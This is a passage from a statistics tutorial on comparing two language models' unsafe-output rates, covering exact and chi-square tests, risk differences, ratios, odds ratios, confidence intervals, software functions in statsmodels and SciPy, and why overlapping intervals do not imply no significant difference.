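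Deciding which tables are "at least as extreme" requires a way to rank them. Current software for Barnard's test commonly ranks them by the z statistic. R. D. Boschloo's 1970 version ranks them by their p-value in Fisher's test, then calculates its own p-value in the same way as Barnard's test. Boschloo's p-value is never higher than Fisher's, so his test finds every difference that Fisher's test finds and some others. In the trial from SciPy's tutorial, 7 of 22 people on a drug for altitude sickness fell ill, compared with 17 of 22 on a placebo. The one-sided p-value was 0.0029 with Fisher's test and 0.0015 with Boschloo's.

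Not everyone accepts that a lower p-value is an improvement. Defenders of Fisher's test argue that the total number of unsafe outputs contains almost no information about which model is worse, so the calculation should include only tables with the same total. Barnard came to agree and disowned his test in 1949. Opponents argue that an analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm cares about that risk over all the studies that might have happened, whatever their totals. The second argument seems more natural for comparing two language models, since a new draw of prompts would produce a new total.

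Egon Pearson, Karl's son, proposed the simpler remedy of multiplying χ² by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of outputs. The factor comes from using the exact variance of the count in Fisher's card deal, which has N − 1 in its denominator where Pearson's formula has N. The change matters only in very small studies. With 600 outputs, it lowers χ² from 4.775 to 4.767 and leaves the p-value at 0.029.

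Another compromise is the mid-p version of Fisher's test, which adds half the probability of the observed table to the full probability of the more extreme ones. If the two-sided p-value includes an equally likely table on the opposite side, that table counts half too. For models A and B, the mid-p value is 0.030. Lydersen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables* that mid-p tests can exceed the 5% limit, but seldom by much.

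### A sparse table: 0 of 300 against 6 of 300

Suppose one model gives no unsafe outputs on 300 prompts and another gives 6. The pooled rate is 1%, so the expected counts are 3 unsafe and 297 safe for each model. Pearson's χ² is 9/3 + 9/3 + 9/297 + 9/297, or 6.06.

The next table adds a study with one fewer unsafe output, 0 against 5.

| Test | 48 against 30 | 0 against 6 | 0 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
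| Pearson | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| N−1 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| Fisher, mid-p | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Fisher | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.061 |
| Yates | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.072 |

For 0 against 6, Fisher's p-value is twice Pearson's, and Yates's is nearly three times Pearson's. Barnard's test gives a value close to Pearson's, and Boschloo's gives roughly 0.025. The difference is significant at 0.05 under all of these tests, but 0 against 5 is significant under only some of them.

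The choice between the p-values 0.014 and 0.030 depends on how often each test gives a false positive. We can calculate this by listing every possible table and adding up the probabilities of those that give a significant result. If both models have a true rate of 1% and each receives 300 prompts, Pearson's test and the N−1 test give a significant result in 4.6% of studies, close to the intended 5%. Fisher's test and Yates's correction do so in only 1.2%. If the true rate is 2.5%, Pearson's test gives a false positive in 5.1% of studies, slightly above the intended 5%.

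Fisher's test has a low false-alarm rate, but it also misses more real differences than Pearson's test. Suppose that one model is never unsafe on these prompts and the other has a true unsafe-output rate of 2%. Pearson's test is significant when the counts are at least 4 against 0, which would happen in 85% of studies. Fisher's test is significant only when the counts are at least 6 against 0, which would happen in 56%.

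### The rule that expected counts should be at least 5

A common textbook rule is to use the chi-square test only if every expected count is at least 5, and Fisher's test otherwise. Under this rule, the 0-against-6 table requires Fisher's test because two of its expected counts are 3. When both models receive the same number of prompts, the smallest expected count is normally half the total number of unsafe outputs, so the chi-square test requires at least 10 unsafe outputs from the two models combined.

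SciPy's documentation gives a stricter guideline, that the observed counts must also be at least 5. The extra requirement makes little sense for comparing two models. If one model gave 0 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts and the other gave 40 on 300, the expected unsafe counts would be 20 each, and the approximation would be fine even though one observed count is zero.

Textbooks take this rule from Fisher and from the statistician William Cochran, who remarked that the number 5 was arbitrary. Campbell (2007), in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*, tested the rule by computer, comparing the false-alarm rates of seven two-sided tests: Pearson's, Yates's, the N−1 test and four versions of Fisher's, two of which used mid-p values. Campbell found it best to use the N−1 test when every expected count is at least 1, and otherwise to use Fisher's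 test with the two-sided definition given above, which adds up the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one. This policy detected more real differences than Cochran's rule.

For two models with equal numbers of prompts, Campbell's rule permits the N−1 test when there are at least 2 unsafe outputs in total. The rule therefore supports the p-value of 0.014 for 0 against 6 unsafe outputs, as do the false-alarm rates above.

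Some limit is still necessary, particularly when one model receives far fewer prompts than the other. Suppose an analyst tests an established model on 300 prompts and a new, expensive one on 30. The established model gives no unsafe outputs and the new one gives one. Pearson's χ² is 10.0 (p = 0.0015), which overstates the evidence for a difference. If the two models are equally safe and there is one unsafe output among the 330, the chance that it comes from the new model is 30/330, or 9%. Fisher's test gives this same value, p = 0.09. Under both Cochran's rule and Campbell's, the analyst would have used Fisher's test, because the smallest expected count is only 0.09.

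Other specialists recommend different tests. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in their 2009 *Statistics in Medicine* tutorial *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, prefer tests like Barnard's and Boschloo's. These tests keep the guarantee and generally find more real differences than Fisher's test in small and moderate samples, and the tutorial points out that the amount of computing they need is no longer a reason to avoid them. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina also favour Barnard's test or the mid-p version for certain sample sizes. However, the LibreTexts online textbook chapter *Fisher's Exact Test* recommends Fisher's test whenever the total sample is below 1,000, which would include the 600 outputs of models A and B.

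The disagreement is mostly about how much it matters if the false-alarm rate occasionally exceeds 5%. For a routine comparison on a few hundred prompts per model, a rate of 5.1% seems harmless, and the N−1 test is the simplest good choice. If a regulator or a contract requires that the rate never exceed 5%, Boschloo's test guarantees this with less loss of power than Fisher's. Using Fisher's test for all sample sizes below 1,000 protects against false alarms, but in safety work missing a real difference can be the more serious mistake.

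Larger tables raise the same problem. In Hu and colleagues' table of relevance and severity, only 7 of 1,250 responses had the highest severity and about 29 had the lowest relevance, so the expected count for the cell combining the two was about 0.16. The team used a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times, recalculates χ² after each shuffle and counts how often it is at least as high as the observed value. The p-value was 0.0003. Shuffling keeps both margins fixed, as in Fisher's card deal, so this p-value is also conditional on the totals. R's `chisq.test` offers the same kind of simulation through `simulate.p.value = TRUE`. According to R Documentation, this simulation corresponds to the sampling situation of Fisher's test rather than the usual one for chi-square.

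### Choosing the test before seeing the data

With counts of 0 and 5, Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.025 and Yates's gives 0.072. Both calculations are correct, so an analyst could report whichever supports the conclusion they hope for. But if they choose the test after seeing the result, the p-value loses its usual meaning, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a procedure fixed in advance.

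Pearson's p-value is lower than Fisher's in nearly every table. An analyst who runs both tests and reports whichever is significant therefore has, in effect, Pearson's false-alarm rate, even when the report names Fisher's test. Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing which model did worse is more damaging, because it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%.

Different tests can give different p-values for the same data, so a reader who sees only one could misjudge how settled a result is. Lydersen's slides include a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which 1 of 34 children survived for 24 hours after a high dose and 7 of 34 after a standard dose. Fisher's test gives p = 0.054, and a Barnard-type exact test gives 0.028. Pearson's test gives 0.024, but the two smallest expected counts are 4, which is too low for this test under the usual rule.

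The plan for a model comparison can name the test in one sentence, for instance "the N−1 chi-square test, two-sided, at the 0.05 level, or Fisher's exact test if any expected count is below 1". This condition is legitimate because expected counts depend only on the table's margins, so the analyst can choose the test from the total number of unsafe outputs without knowing how they divide between the models. The plan should also name the software function and its correction setting, since the defaults differ.

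### Why χ² does not measure the size of a difference

Suppose the analyst repeats the comparison with ten times as many prompts and every count grows tenfold, so that model A gives 480 unsafe outputs on 3,000 prompts and model B gives 300 on 3,000. The rates are still 16% and 10%. But each squared gap between observed and expected counts is a hundred times as large, and the expected count it is divided by is only ten times as large. So χ² grows tenfold, from 4.77 to 47.7, and the p-value drops from 0.029 to about 5 in a trillion.

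With half the original prompts, the two models produce 24 and 15 unsafe outputs on 150 prompts each, which gives a χ² of 2.39 and a p-value of 0.12. All three studies estimate the same difference of 6 percentage points, but χ² varies so much between them because it equals nD²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)), in which the squared difference is multiplied by the number of prompts.

χ² values from studies of different sizes therefore can't be ranked against each other. Two models with χ² = 20 on 5,000 prompts per model may differ by less than two with χ² = 5 on 200 prompts per model. Dividing χ² by the total number of outputs and taking the square root gives phi, a measure that doesn't depend on sample size, but most readers will find the two rates, and the difference or ratio between them, easier to interpret.

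## Measuring how large the difference is

χ² grows with the number of prompts, so an analyst needs a different measure to say how far apart two models are. Several are in common use, and all are calculated from the two models' rates, 16% for model A and 10% for model B.

| Measure | Calculation | A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk difference | pA − pB | 6 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat | 1 / difference | 17 prompts |
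| Risk ratio | pA / pB | 1.60 |
| Odds ratio | odds for A / odds for B | 1.71 |
| Phi | √(χ²/N) | 0.09 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √pA − 2 arcsin √pB | 0.18 |

These numbers describe the same result but are useful for different decisions, and some are misleading on their own. Each is an estimate, so it should be reported with an interval.

### The absolute risk difference

Subtracting the rates gives a difference of 6 percentage points. "6% lower" would be ambiguous, because it could also mean 6% of 16%, which is less than one point. When the difference is an improvement, such as from switching from A to B, analysts call it the absolute risk reduction.

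Multiplying the difference by the number of prompts gives the expected change in the number of unsafe outputs. A company that handles 10,000 prompts a day from the same source would expect about 600 fewer unsafe outputs a day from model B. The difference is therefore the right measure for deciding whether to switch models, since the number of complaints and reviews and the amount of harm depend on how many unsafe outputs there are.

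The number needed to treat is the reciprocal of the risk difference. In medicine, it is the number of patients a doctor must treat for one more to benefit. Here it is 1/0.06, or about 16.7, which analysts round up to 17. The company therefore avoids about one unsafe output for every 17 prompts it sends to B instead of A. If B costs one cent more per prompt, avoiding one unsafe output costs about 17 cents.

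To get an interval for this number, the analyst takes the reciprocals of the limits for the difference. Those limits are 0.6 and 11.4 points, as shown below, so the company would avoid one unsafe output per 9 to 166 prompts. This method fails if the interval for the difference includes zero. If that interval runs from −2 to 10 points, for example, the reciprocals are −50 and 10. The resulting interval covers every benefit from one avoided output per 10 prompts down to none, and every harm from none up to one extra unsafe output per 50 prompts, rather than the values between −50 and 10. Few readers will follow that, so in such cases it is better to report only the difference.

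### The risk ratio

Dividing A's rate by B's gives 1.60, so A's rate is 60% higher. Dividing B's rate by A's gives 0.625, so B's rate is 37.5% lower. Both percentages are correct, so a report should state which model is the baseline. The word "risk" in "risk ratio" comes from medicine, but GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, points out that the measure is a ratio of two proportions.

The ratio suits questions about the models themselves, such as whether a new round of safety training halved the rate. It is also more likely than the difference to hold for another population of prompts. Suppose model A's rate in ordinary use is 0.2%. If the ratio of 1.60 still holds there, B's rate is about 0.125%. The difference of 6 percentage points cannot hold there, because B's rate would be negative. The ratio may change too, so this is a guess that the company should check on its own traffic.

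A ratio hides the size of the rates, and a difference hides their proportion:

| Rates | Risk ratio | Difference | Extra unsafe outputs per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% against 1% | 2.00 | 1 point | 100 |
| 40% against 20% | 2.00 | 20 points | 2,000 |
| 41% against 40% | 1.03 | 1 point | 100 |

A headline that one model is "twice as unsafe" fits both of the first two rows, although the second involves twenty times as many extra unsafe outputs. The first and third rows both show a one-point gap, but the better model's rate is half the other's in the first row and almost the same in the third. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a chapter of a statistics software manual, includes the argument that a percentage often communicates the effect of a treatment better than the absolute change. This is reasonable when the reader already knows the baseline rate, but readers of a model comparison usually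 don't. Printing both rates next to the ratio and the difference solves the problem. For example, the tenfold ratio between DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini is easier to interpret beside the rates of 12% and 1.2%.

The risk ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts unsafe or safe outputs. The safe rates are 84% for A and 90% for B, a ratio of 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. A's unsafe-output rate is 60% higher than B's, yet its safe rate is only 7% lower. Some developers publish the share of outputs that pass, and dividing two such scores gives a ratio near 1 for almost any pair of modern models, which can hide a large difference in their unsafe rates. Subtracting each score from 1 before dividing gives the ratio of unsafe rates.

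### The odds ratio

The odds of an unsafe output are the number of unsafe outputs divided by the number of safe ones. For model A they are 48/252, or 0.190, and for model B they are 30/270, or 0.111. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71.

If the analyst counts safe outputs instead of unsafe ones, the odds ratio inverts from 1.71 to 0.58 (1/1.71), and the difference changes sign, from 6 to −6 points. Both measures therefore describe the same gap whichever outputs are counted.

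The drawback is that people tend to read an odds ratio as a risk ratio. The two are related by

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − pB)/(1 − pA)

When both rates are low, the last factor is close to 1, and mistaking the odds ratio for the risk ratio is harmless. For example, rates of 2% and 1% give an odds ratio of 2.02 and a risk ratio of 2. The gap is large at high rates. If one model is unsafe on 60% of prompts and the other on 40%, the odds ratio is 1.5/0.667, or 2.25, but the risk ratio is only 1.5, so it would be false to say that the first model is "more than twice as likely" to produce unsafe output. Attack prompts often produce rates this high.

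Odds ratios still have two advantages, both listed by NCSS. Logistic regression, the standard method for estimating the gap between models while adjusting for topic or writing style, produces odds ratios. Odds ratios also work when the analyst samples by label. Suppose an analyst pulls 200 unsafe and 200 safe outputs from a company's logs and looks up which model wrote each one. Because the analyst chose how many unsafe and safe outputs to include, the sample cannot give either model's rate or the risk ratio, but it can give the odds ratio. A report that uses odds ratios should also give each model's rate where available.

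### The Newcombe interval for the difference

The simplest interval for the difference is the Wald interval, which is 6 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is 2.73 points, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 11.4 points.

That standard error is the square root of the two rates' squared errors added together, because errors in two independent samples partly cancel. Robert Newcombe kept that step in 1998 but replaced the Wald errors with the distances from each sample rate to its Wilson limits. These distances, in percentage points, are

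| | Down to the lower limit | Up to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (16%) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Model B (10%) | 2.91 | 3.92 |

The difference is smallest when A's true rate is low and B's is high, so the lower limit uses A's downward distance and B's upward one:

6 − √(3.71² + 3.92²) = 6 − 5.40 = 0.60

The upper limit uses the other two:

6 + √(4.57² + 2.91²) = 6 + 5.42 = 11.42

The Newcombe interval is therefore 0.6 to 11.4 points, the same as Wald's to one decimal place. With 78 unsafe outputs in total, the Wald interval is already adequate. Newcombe's method matters more when the counts are small, because the Wilson distances don't shrink to zero with the count.

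Some manuals print an equivalent formula that looks different. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference between Two Proportions* (Reed, 2009) gives both forms. For the lower limit, the second form multiplies 1.96 by √(lA(1 − lA)/nA + uB(1 − uB)/nB), where lA is A's lower Wilson limit and uB is B's upper one. The two forms agree because each Wilson limit lies exactly 1.96 standard errors from the sample rate, when the standard error is calculated from the limit itself.

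A simpler correction is the Agresti–Caffo interval, which adds one unsafe and one safe output to each model's results and then applies the Wald formula. For models A and B, it gives 0.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

### The Katz interval for the ratio

Ratios need a different approach because their sampling distribution is lopsided. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. On a logarithmic scale, the distribution is closer to normal, and ratios of 0.5 (half the rate) and 2 (double the rate) are equally far from 1. In 1978, David Katz and colleagues published a method that calculates a confidence interval on this scale and then converts its endpoints back to ratios.

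The variance of the logarithm of a sample rate is approximately (1 − p)/(np), which the analyst estimates as 1/x − 1/n for x unsafe outputs on n prompts. Adding the two models' variances gives the standard error of the log ratio. With a unsafe outputs from the first model and b from the second, it is

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

For models A and B, the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/48 − 1/300 + 1/30 − 1/300), or 0.218. The natural logarithm of the risk ratio, 1.60, is 0.470, and 1.96 standard errors are 0.427, so the interval on the log scale is 0.043 to 0.897. Taking exponentials gives an interval of 1.04 to 2.45 for the risk ratio.

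A's rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% higher than B's to almost two and a half times as high. The interval is wide because its width depends mainly on the counts of unsafe outputs, through 1/a and 1/b, and both counts are small. If the analyst had used ten times as many prompts, 3,000 per model, and found the same 48 and 30 unsafe outputs, the ratio would still be 1.60 and its interval would be 1.02 to 2.52, slightly wider than before. The interval for the difference between the two rates would be much narrower, though.

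The odds ratio has a similar interval, named after Barnet Woolf. The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. For A and B, the interval is 1.05 to 2.79.

### Score intervals, and why an interval can contradict the test

The Wilson interval for one rate contains every candidate rate that a score test does not reject. Olli Miettinen and Markku Nurminen extended this idea to comparisons of two rates in 1985. For each candidate difference, their method finds the best-fitting pair of rates that differ by exactly that amount. It calculates the standard error from those rates, then includes the candidate in the interval if the observed difference is within 1.96 standard errors of it.

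For a candidate difference of 12 points, the best-fitting rates are 20.1% for A and 8.1% for B. These give a standard error of 2.80 points, and 1.96 times that is 5.5 points. The observed difference is 6 points away from 12, which is more than 5.5, so the method rejects 12. Repeating this for other candidates gives an interval of 0.6 to 11.5 points. P. A. R. Koopman had published the equivalent method for ratios in 1984, and his interval for A and B is 1.05 to 2.45. Neither interval has a convenient formula for its limits, so a computer searches for them.

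The advantage of score intervals is that they agree with the chi-square test. For a candidate difference of zero, the best-fitting rates are both the pooled rate of 13%, and the calculation becomes the z-test from which χ² comes. The interval therefore leaves out zero exactly when the test is significant. The other intervals use different standard errors, so they can disagree with the test when the p-value is close to 0.05. If A had given 46 unsafe outputs instead of 48, Pearson's p-value would be 0.0495, and the lower limits would be

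| Interval | Lower limit | Includes equal rates? |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, difference | 0.03 points | No |
| Newcombe, difference | −0.01 points | Yes |
| Miettinen–Nurminen, difference | 0.01 points | No |
| Katz, ratio | 0.996 | Yes |
| Koopman, ratio | 1.001 | No |

An analyst who reports Pearson's test with a Newcombe interval would have to explain why the result is significant but the interval includes zero. The evidence doesn't really conflict, since the limits differ by no more than 0.05 points. All of them indicate that A's rate is probably higher, though the difference could be negligible.

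Score intervals come in two versions. Miettinen and Nurminen multiply the variance by N/(N − 1), where N is the total number of outputs, and Robert Mee's version omits this factor. According to *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a guide from PSI AIMS, a group of drug-industry statisticians, Mee's and Koopman's intervals agree with Pearson's chi-square test, while Miettinen and Nurminen's agrees with the N−1 test. An analyst who follows Campbell and uses the N−1 test should therefore choose the Miettinen–Nurminen interval.

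A test and a confidence interval can disagree even when the same program computes both. The companion guide, PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in SAS*, has an example in which 36 of 154 patients responded to a treatment and 12 of 77 responded to a placebo. The SAS test of whether the treatment's response rate could be 3.6 percentage points below the placebo's gives p = 0.0248, which rules out a deficit that large at the one-sided 2.5% level. The Miettinen–Nurminen interval from the same SAS procedure extends just below −3.6 points, so it does not rule out that deficit. The results differ because the test omits the factor N/(N − 1), which the interval includes.

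The same data show that an "exact" interval can be useless. The observed ratio is 1.5, with a Katz interval of 0.83 to 2.71 and a Koopman interval of 0.85 to 2.73. One exact method, by Thomas Santner and Mark Snell, gives 0.03 to 23,698. Such methods guarantee their coverage in the worst case, and here that guarantee makes the interval too wide to be informative about the treatment.

### Published coverage comparisons

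Statisticians have also compared the coverage of the intervals for a difference. *New Intervals for the Difference Between Two Independent Binomial Proportions* (Zhou, Tsao and Qin, 2003) averages the coverage over a range of true rates for groups of 15 and 30. *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions* (Krishnamoorthy and Zhang, 2015) calculates the coverage for each of 10,000 random pairs of true rates from 0% to 100%. The figures below are for 95% intervals.

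| Setting | Wald | Newcombe | Agresti–Caffo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: 15 per group, equal rates | 91.0% | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| 30 per group, equal rates | 94.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| 15 per group, rates 80 points apart | 81.0% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Krishnamoorthy and Zhang: 80 per group, median pair | 94.6% | 95.1% | not tested |
| 80 per group, worst pair | 86.1% | 93.1% | not tested |

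The Wald interval improves with sample size. With 80 per group, its median coverage is close to the nominal level, but its worst-case coverage is still 9 percentage points too low. Reed reached a similar conclusion for groups of 10 and 20, and recommends either the Newcombe or the Agresti–Caffo interval.

Safety evaluations are often closer to the worst case than to the median. The Wald interval does badly when both rates are below 1%, which is rare among pairs drawn evenly from 0% to 100% but may be true of two well-trained models. If the true rates are 0.5% and 0.05% and each model receives 300 prompts, summing the binomial probabilities shows that the Wald interval contains the true difference in only 78% of studies. In 22% of studies the first model gives no unsafe outputs, and the whole Wald interval then lies below the true difference. Newcombe's interval contains the true difference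 in over 99% of studies, so it is conservative here.

The evidence does not clearly favor either Newcombe's interval or Miettinen and Nurminen's. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang found them comparable. With groups of 30 and 35, median coverage was 95.0% for Newcombe and 95.1% for Miettinen–Nurminen, and minimum coverage was 89.3% and 91.0%, respectively. According to Quantargo's help page for *BinomDiffCI*, an R function that offers eleven methods, the choice is still under discussion, but recommendations are converging on Miettinen–Nurminen. For a few hundred prompts per model, either is a good choice. Newcombe's is convenient in a spreadsheet, and Miettinen–Nurminen's fits a report that also gives an N−1 test.

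For ratios, GraphPad recommends Koopman's interval over Katz's as more accurate. PSI AIMS adds that score intervals for ratios tend to miss the true ratio more often on one side than the other, especially when group sizes are unequal. This matters for one-sided claims, such as "A's rate is at least 1.2 times B's". SCAS, a corrected version of the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, addresses this problem.

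### When one model gives no unsafe outputs

Suppose one model gives 6 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts and the other gives none. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its Newcombe interval runs from 0.3 to 4.3 points. The risk ratio would require dividing by zero. Krishnamoorthy and Zhang consider the ratio meaningless in this case, and the Katz formula fails because it contains 1/b, and b is zero here. The R function *Katz log CI 2x2* (2024) returns an interval of 0 to infinity.

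A common remedy for a zero count is to add 0.5 to each model's count of unsafe outputs and to its number of prompts. The ratio becomes 6.5/0.5, or 13, with an interval of 0.74 to 230. The 13 depends almost entirely on the choice of 0.5. For some of its tests, NCSS suggests changing a zero to a small number such as 0.01, which would give a ratio of 600 here. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much safer the second model is.

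Koopman's method needs no added constant and gives an interval of about 1.6 to infinity, which describes the data sensibly. Six unsafe outputs against none is reasonable evidence that the first model's rate is higher (Pearson's test gives p = 0.014), but a count of zero sets no upper limit on the ratio. The interval calculated by adding 0.5 to the counts includes 1 and would hide this evidence. The most useful report gives the two counts, the difference with its interval, and the lower limit for the ratio.

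If neither model gives any unsafe outputs, the data contain no information about the ratio, but they limit the difference. With 300 prompts per model, the Newcombe interval is −1.3 to 1.3 points, while the Wald interval is 0 to 0. PSI AIMS warns that the main SAS procedure, as of version 9.4, prints no interval in this case, although a valid one exists and the analyst should report it. Zero counts for both models can easily occur when an analyst splits the prompts into categories.

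### Phi, Cohen's h and the label "small effect"

Phi is the correlation between model and label, with each coded as 0 or 1. For models A and B it is √(4.77/600), or 0.09. Phi is useful for comparing tables of different sizes, but it can reach 1 only if one model is always unsafe and the other never is. When unsafe outputs are rare, it is therefore low however much the models differ. If A had produced all 78 unsafe outputs, phi would still be only 0.39.

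Cohen's h is the difference between the two rates after each rate p is transformed to 2 arcsin √p, in radians. The transformed rates are 0.823 for A and 0.644 for B, so h is 0.18. With n prompts, the standard error of a transformed rate is about 1/√n whatever the rate, so a given h takes about the same number of prompts to detect at 5% as at 50%. This makes h convenient for working out how many prompts a study needs. It is less useful for describing a result, because a difference of 0.18 in transformed rates is hard to picture.

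Cohen called an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and he gave phi the same labels at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. By these standards, the difference between A and B is too small to count even as small, although A gives 60% more unsafe outputs. Cohen meant the labels for researchers who had no better guide in their own field, and a safety analyst nearly always has one.

The labels are most misleading for rare, severe outputs. Suppose one model gives working instructions for a poison on 1% of a set of prompts and another does so on 0.1%. Then h is 0.14 and phi is 0.06, both below the threshold for "small", but the first model would give 9,000 more sets of instructions per million such prompts. If the models instead made mildly rude jokes on 60% and 50% of prompts, h would be 0.20, which counts as "small". Neither measure reflects how harmful the outputs are. A better standard is the smallest difference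 that would change the company's decision. The company can set it before the study, in unsafe outputs per thousand or million prompts, with a stricter limit for more dangerous outputs.

### What statsmodels and SciPy provide

statsmodels provides intervals for all three main measures in one function. For the difference, `confint_proportions_2indep(48, 300, 30, 300)` returns the Newcombe interval, 0.6 to 11.4 points. Adding `method='score'` gives the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, and adding `correction=False` as well gives Mee's. Wald and Agresti–Caffo are also available. The documentation marks the function as experimental and warns that the defaults might change, so it is safest to name the method explicitly.

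With `compare='ratio'`, statsmodels defaults to the log method with the added halves, even when neither count is zero. For A and B it returns 1.04 to 2.43. Setting `method='log'` gives the plain Katz interval of 1.04 to 2.45, and `method='score'` gives a Koopman-type interval. Because `correction=True` is also the default for the score method, its result includes the factor N/(N − 1). The odds ratio has the same three kinds of interval. With `method='score'` and its default correction, `test_proportions_2indep` performs the N−1 test, which gives a p-value that matches the score intervals. `proportion_effectsize(0.16, 0.10)` calculates Cohen's h.

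SciPy's tools for contingency tables include functions for the risk ratio and odds ratio, but none for the risk difference. The call `relative_risk(48, 300, 30, 300)` returns 1.60, and its result's `confidence_interval()` method uses the Katz formula, according to SciPy's *RelativeRiskResult.confidence_interval*. The function takes four separate numbers instead of a table because swapping the rows or columns would change the ratio, according to SciPy's documentation. `odds_ratio` takes a table and needs `kind='sample'` to return the 1.71 calculated above. Its default estimate treats the margins as fixed, as Fisher's test does. `association([[48, 252], [30, 270]])` returns Cramér's V, which for a 2×2 table is the absolute value of phi.

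## What overlapping confidence intervals do and do not show

Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when their unsafe-output rates differ significantly at the 5% level. Model A's Wilson interval runs from 12.3% to 20.6% and model B's from 7.1% to 13.9%, so they overlap between 12.3% and 13.9%, but the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.029. Readers of a safety evaluation often see only a chart of the rates and intervals, and many mistakenly take overlap to mean that the models don't differ significantly.

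The mistake also appears in work on evaluating language systems. *Comparison of classifiers in challenge scheme* (2023), a paper on ranking competition entries, treats overlapping intervals as enough to conclude that two scores do not differ significantly. Wolfe and Hanley (2002), in *If we're so different, why do we keep overlapping?*, connect the error to the rule that a difference is not significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval includes zero. That rule works for a single interval because it compares the interval with a fixed number, but a second model's rate has its own sampling error.

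### Why separation is stricter than the test

Let D be the gap between the two sample rates, and s₁ and s₂ their standard errors. A Wald interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of its rate, so two intervals are separate only if

D > 1.96(s₁ + s₂)

The difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds 1.96 times its own standard error:

D > 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²)

The overlap check's threshold is always higher than the test's because the check uses s₁ + s₂, while the test uses √(s₁² + s₂²). Squaring s₁ + s₂ gives s₁² + s₂² plus the extra term 2s₁s₂.

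The standard errors for A and B are 2.12 and 1.73 percentage points. The intervals separate only if the gap between the two rates is above 7.5 points, but the difference is significant if the gap is above 5.4. The observed gap is 6 points, so the difference is significant even though the intervals overlap.

If the models had the same true rate, their 95% intervals would usually separate only if A's sample rate were far too high and B's far too low in the same study, which is rare when the errors are independent. When the standard errors are equal and the intervals just touch, the sample rates differ by 3.92 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times each individual standard error, so the z statistic is 3.92/√2, or 2.77, and the p-value is about 0.006. An analyst who requires separate intervals before concluding that the rates differ is therefore testing at about the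 0.6% level, not the 5% level.

An analyst who requires that the intervals not overlap will miss some real differences that the chi-square test would detect. If the true rates are 16% and 10% and each model receives 300 prompts, the chi-square test detects the difference in nearly 60% of studies, but the intervals are separate in fewer than 30%.

Unequal standard errors narrow the gap between the two methods:

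| Ratio of standard errors | p-value when 95% intervals touch | Confidence level at which touching means p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.006 | 83.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.009 | 85.6% |
| 3 to 1 | 0.013 | 87.9% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.021 | 90.4% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.032 | 92.7% |

The standard errors have a ratio of about 2 to 1 when one model receives four times as many prompts as the other and their rates are similar. At 10 to 1, the more precise rate is almost a fixed number, so the single-interval rule nearly works.

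Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the two methods for independent estimates that are roughly normal in large samples. They concluded that separate intervals imply a significant difference, but that overlapping intervals do not rule one out. In their view, analysts should not use overlap for formal testing unless they know its deficiencies and lack the information for a better method. An analyst comparing two models almost always has that information, because the four counts are enough.

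Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, studied the same question with algebra and simulations. They made recommendations for situations with no standard test, such as comparing effective doses from separate regressions in research on insect diseases. Two unsafe-output rates can be compared with several standard tests, so this reason for relying on interval overlap does not apply.

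### Wilson intervals

The thresholds of 7.5 and 5.4 points are approximate for Wilson intervals and the chi-square test, because these use different standard errors from the Wald formula.

When both models receive the same number of prompts n, however, touching intervals give a z-statistic of exactly 1.96√2, or about 2.77, whatever the rates are. Suppose the two Wilson intervals touch at a rate c. A's sample rate is then 1.96√(c(1 − c)/n) above c, and B's is the same distance below it. So c is halfway between the sample rates, which makes it the pooled rate. The z-test divides the gap between the sample rates, 2 × 1.96√(c(1 − c)/n), by √(2c(1 − c)/n), which gives 1.96√2. With unequal numbers of prompts, c is no longer the pooled rate, and the p-values in the table above are approximations.

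The next table keeps B at 30 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts, with an interval of 7.1% to 13.9%, and varies A's count.

| A's unsafe outputs | A's Wilson interval | Overlap with B's interval | p-value (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.9% to 17.6% | 4.0 points | 0.20 |
| 44 | 11.1% to 19.1% | 2.8 points | 0.08 |
| 46 | 11.7% to 19.8% | 2.2 points | 0.0495 |
| 48 | 12.3% to 20.6% | 1.6 points | 0.029 |
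| 53 | 13.8% to 22.4% | 0.1 points | 0.007 |
| 54 | 14.1% to 22.7% | None | 0.005 |

The difference is significant from 46 unsafe outputs upwards, but the intervals don't separate until 54.

The same thing happens when unsafe outputs are rare. If one model produces 0 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts and the other produces 6 on 300, the Wilson intervals are 0% to 1.3% and 0.9% to 4.3%. They overlap, although Pearson's test gives p = 0.014.

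### Cumming's half-an-arm rule

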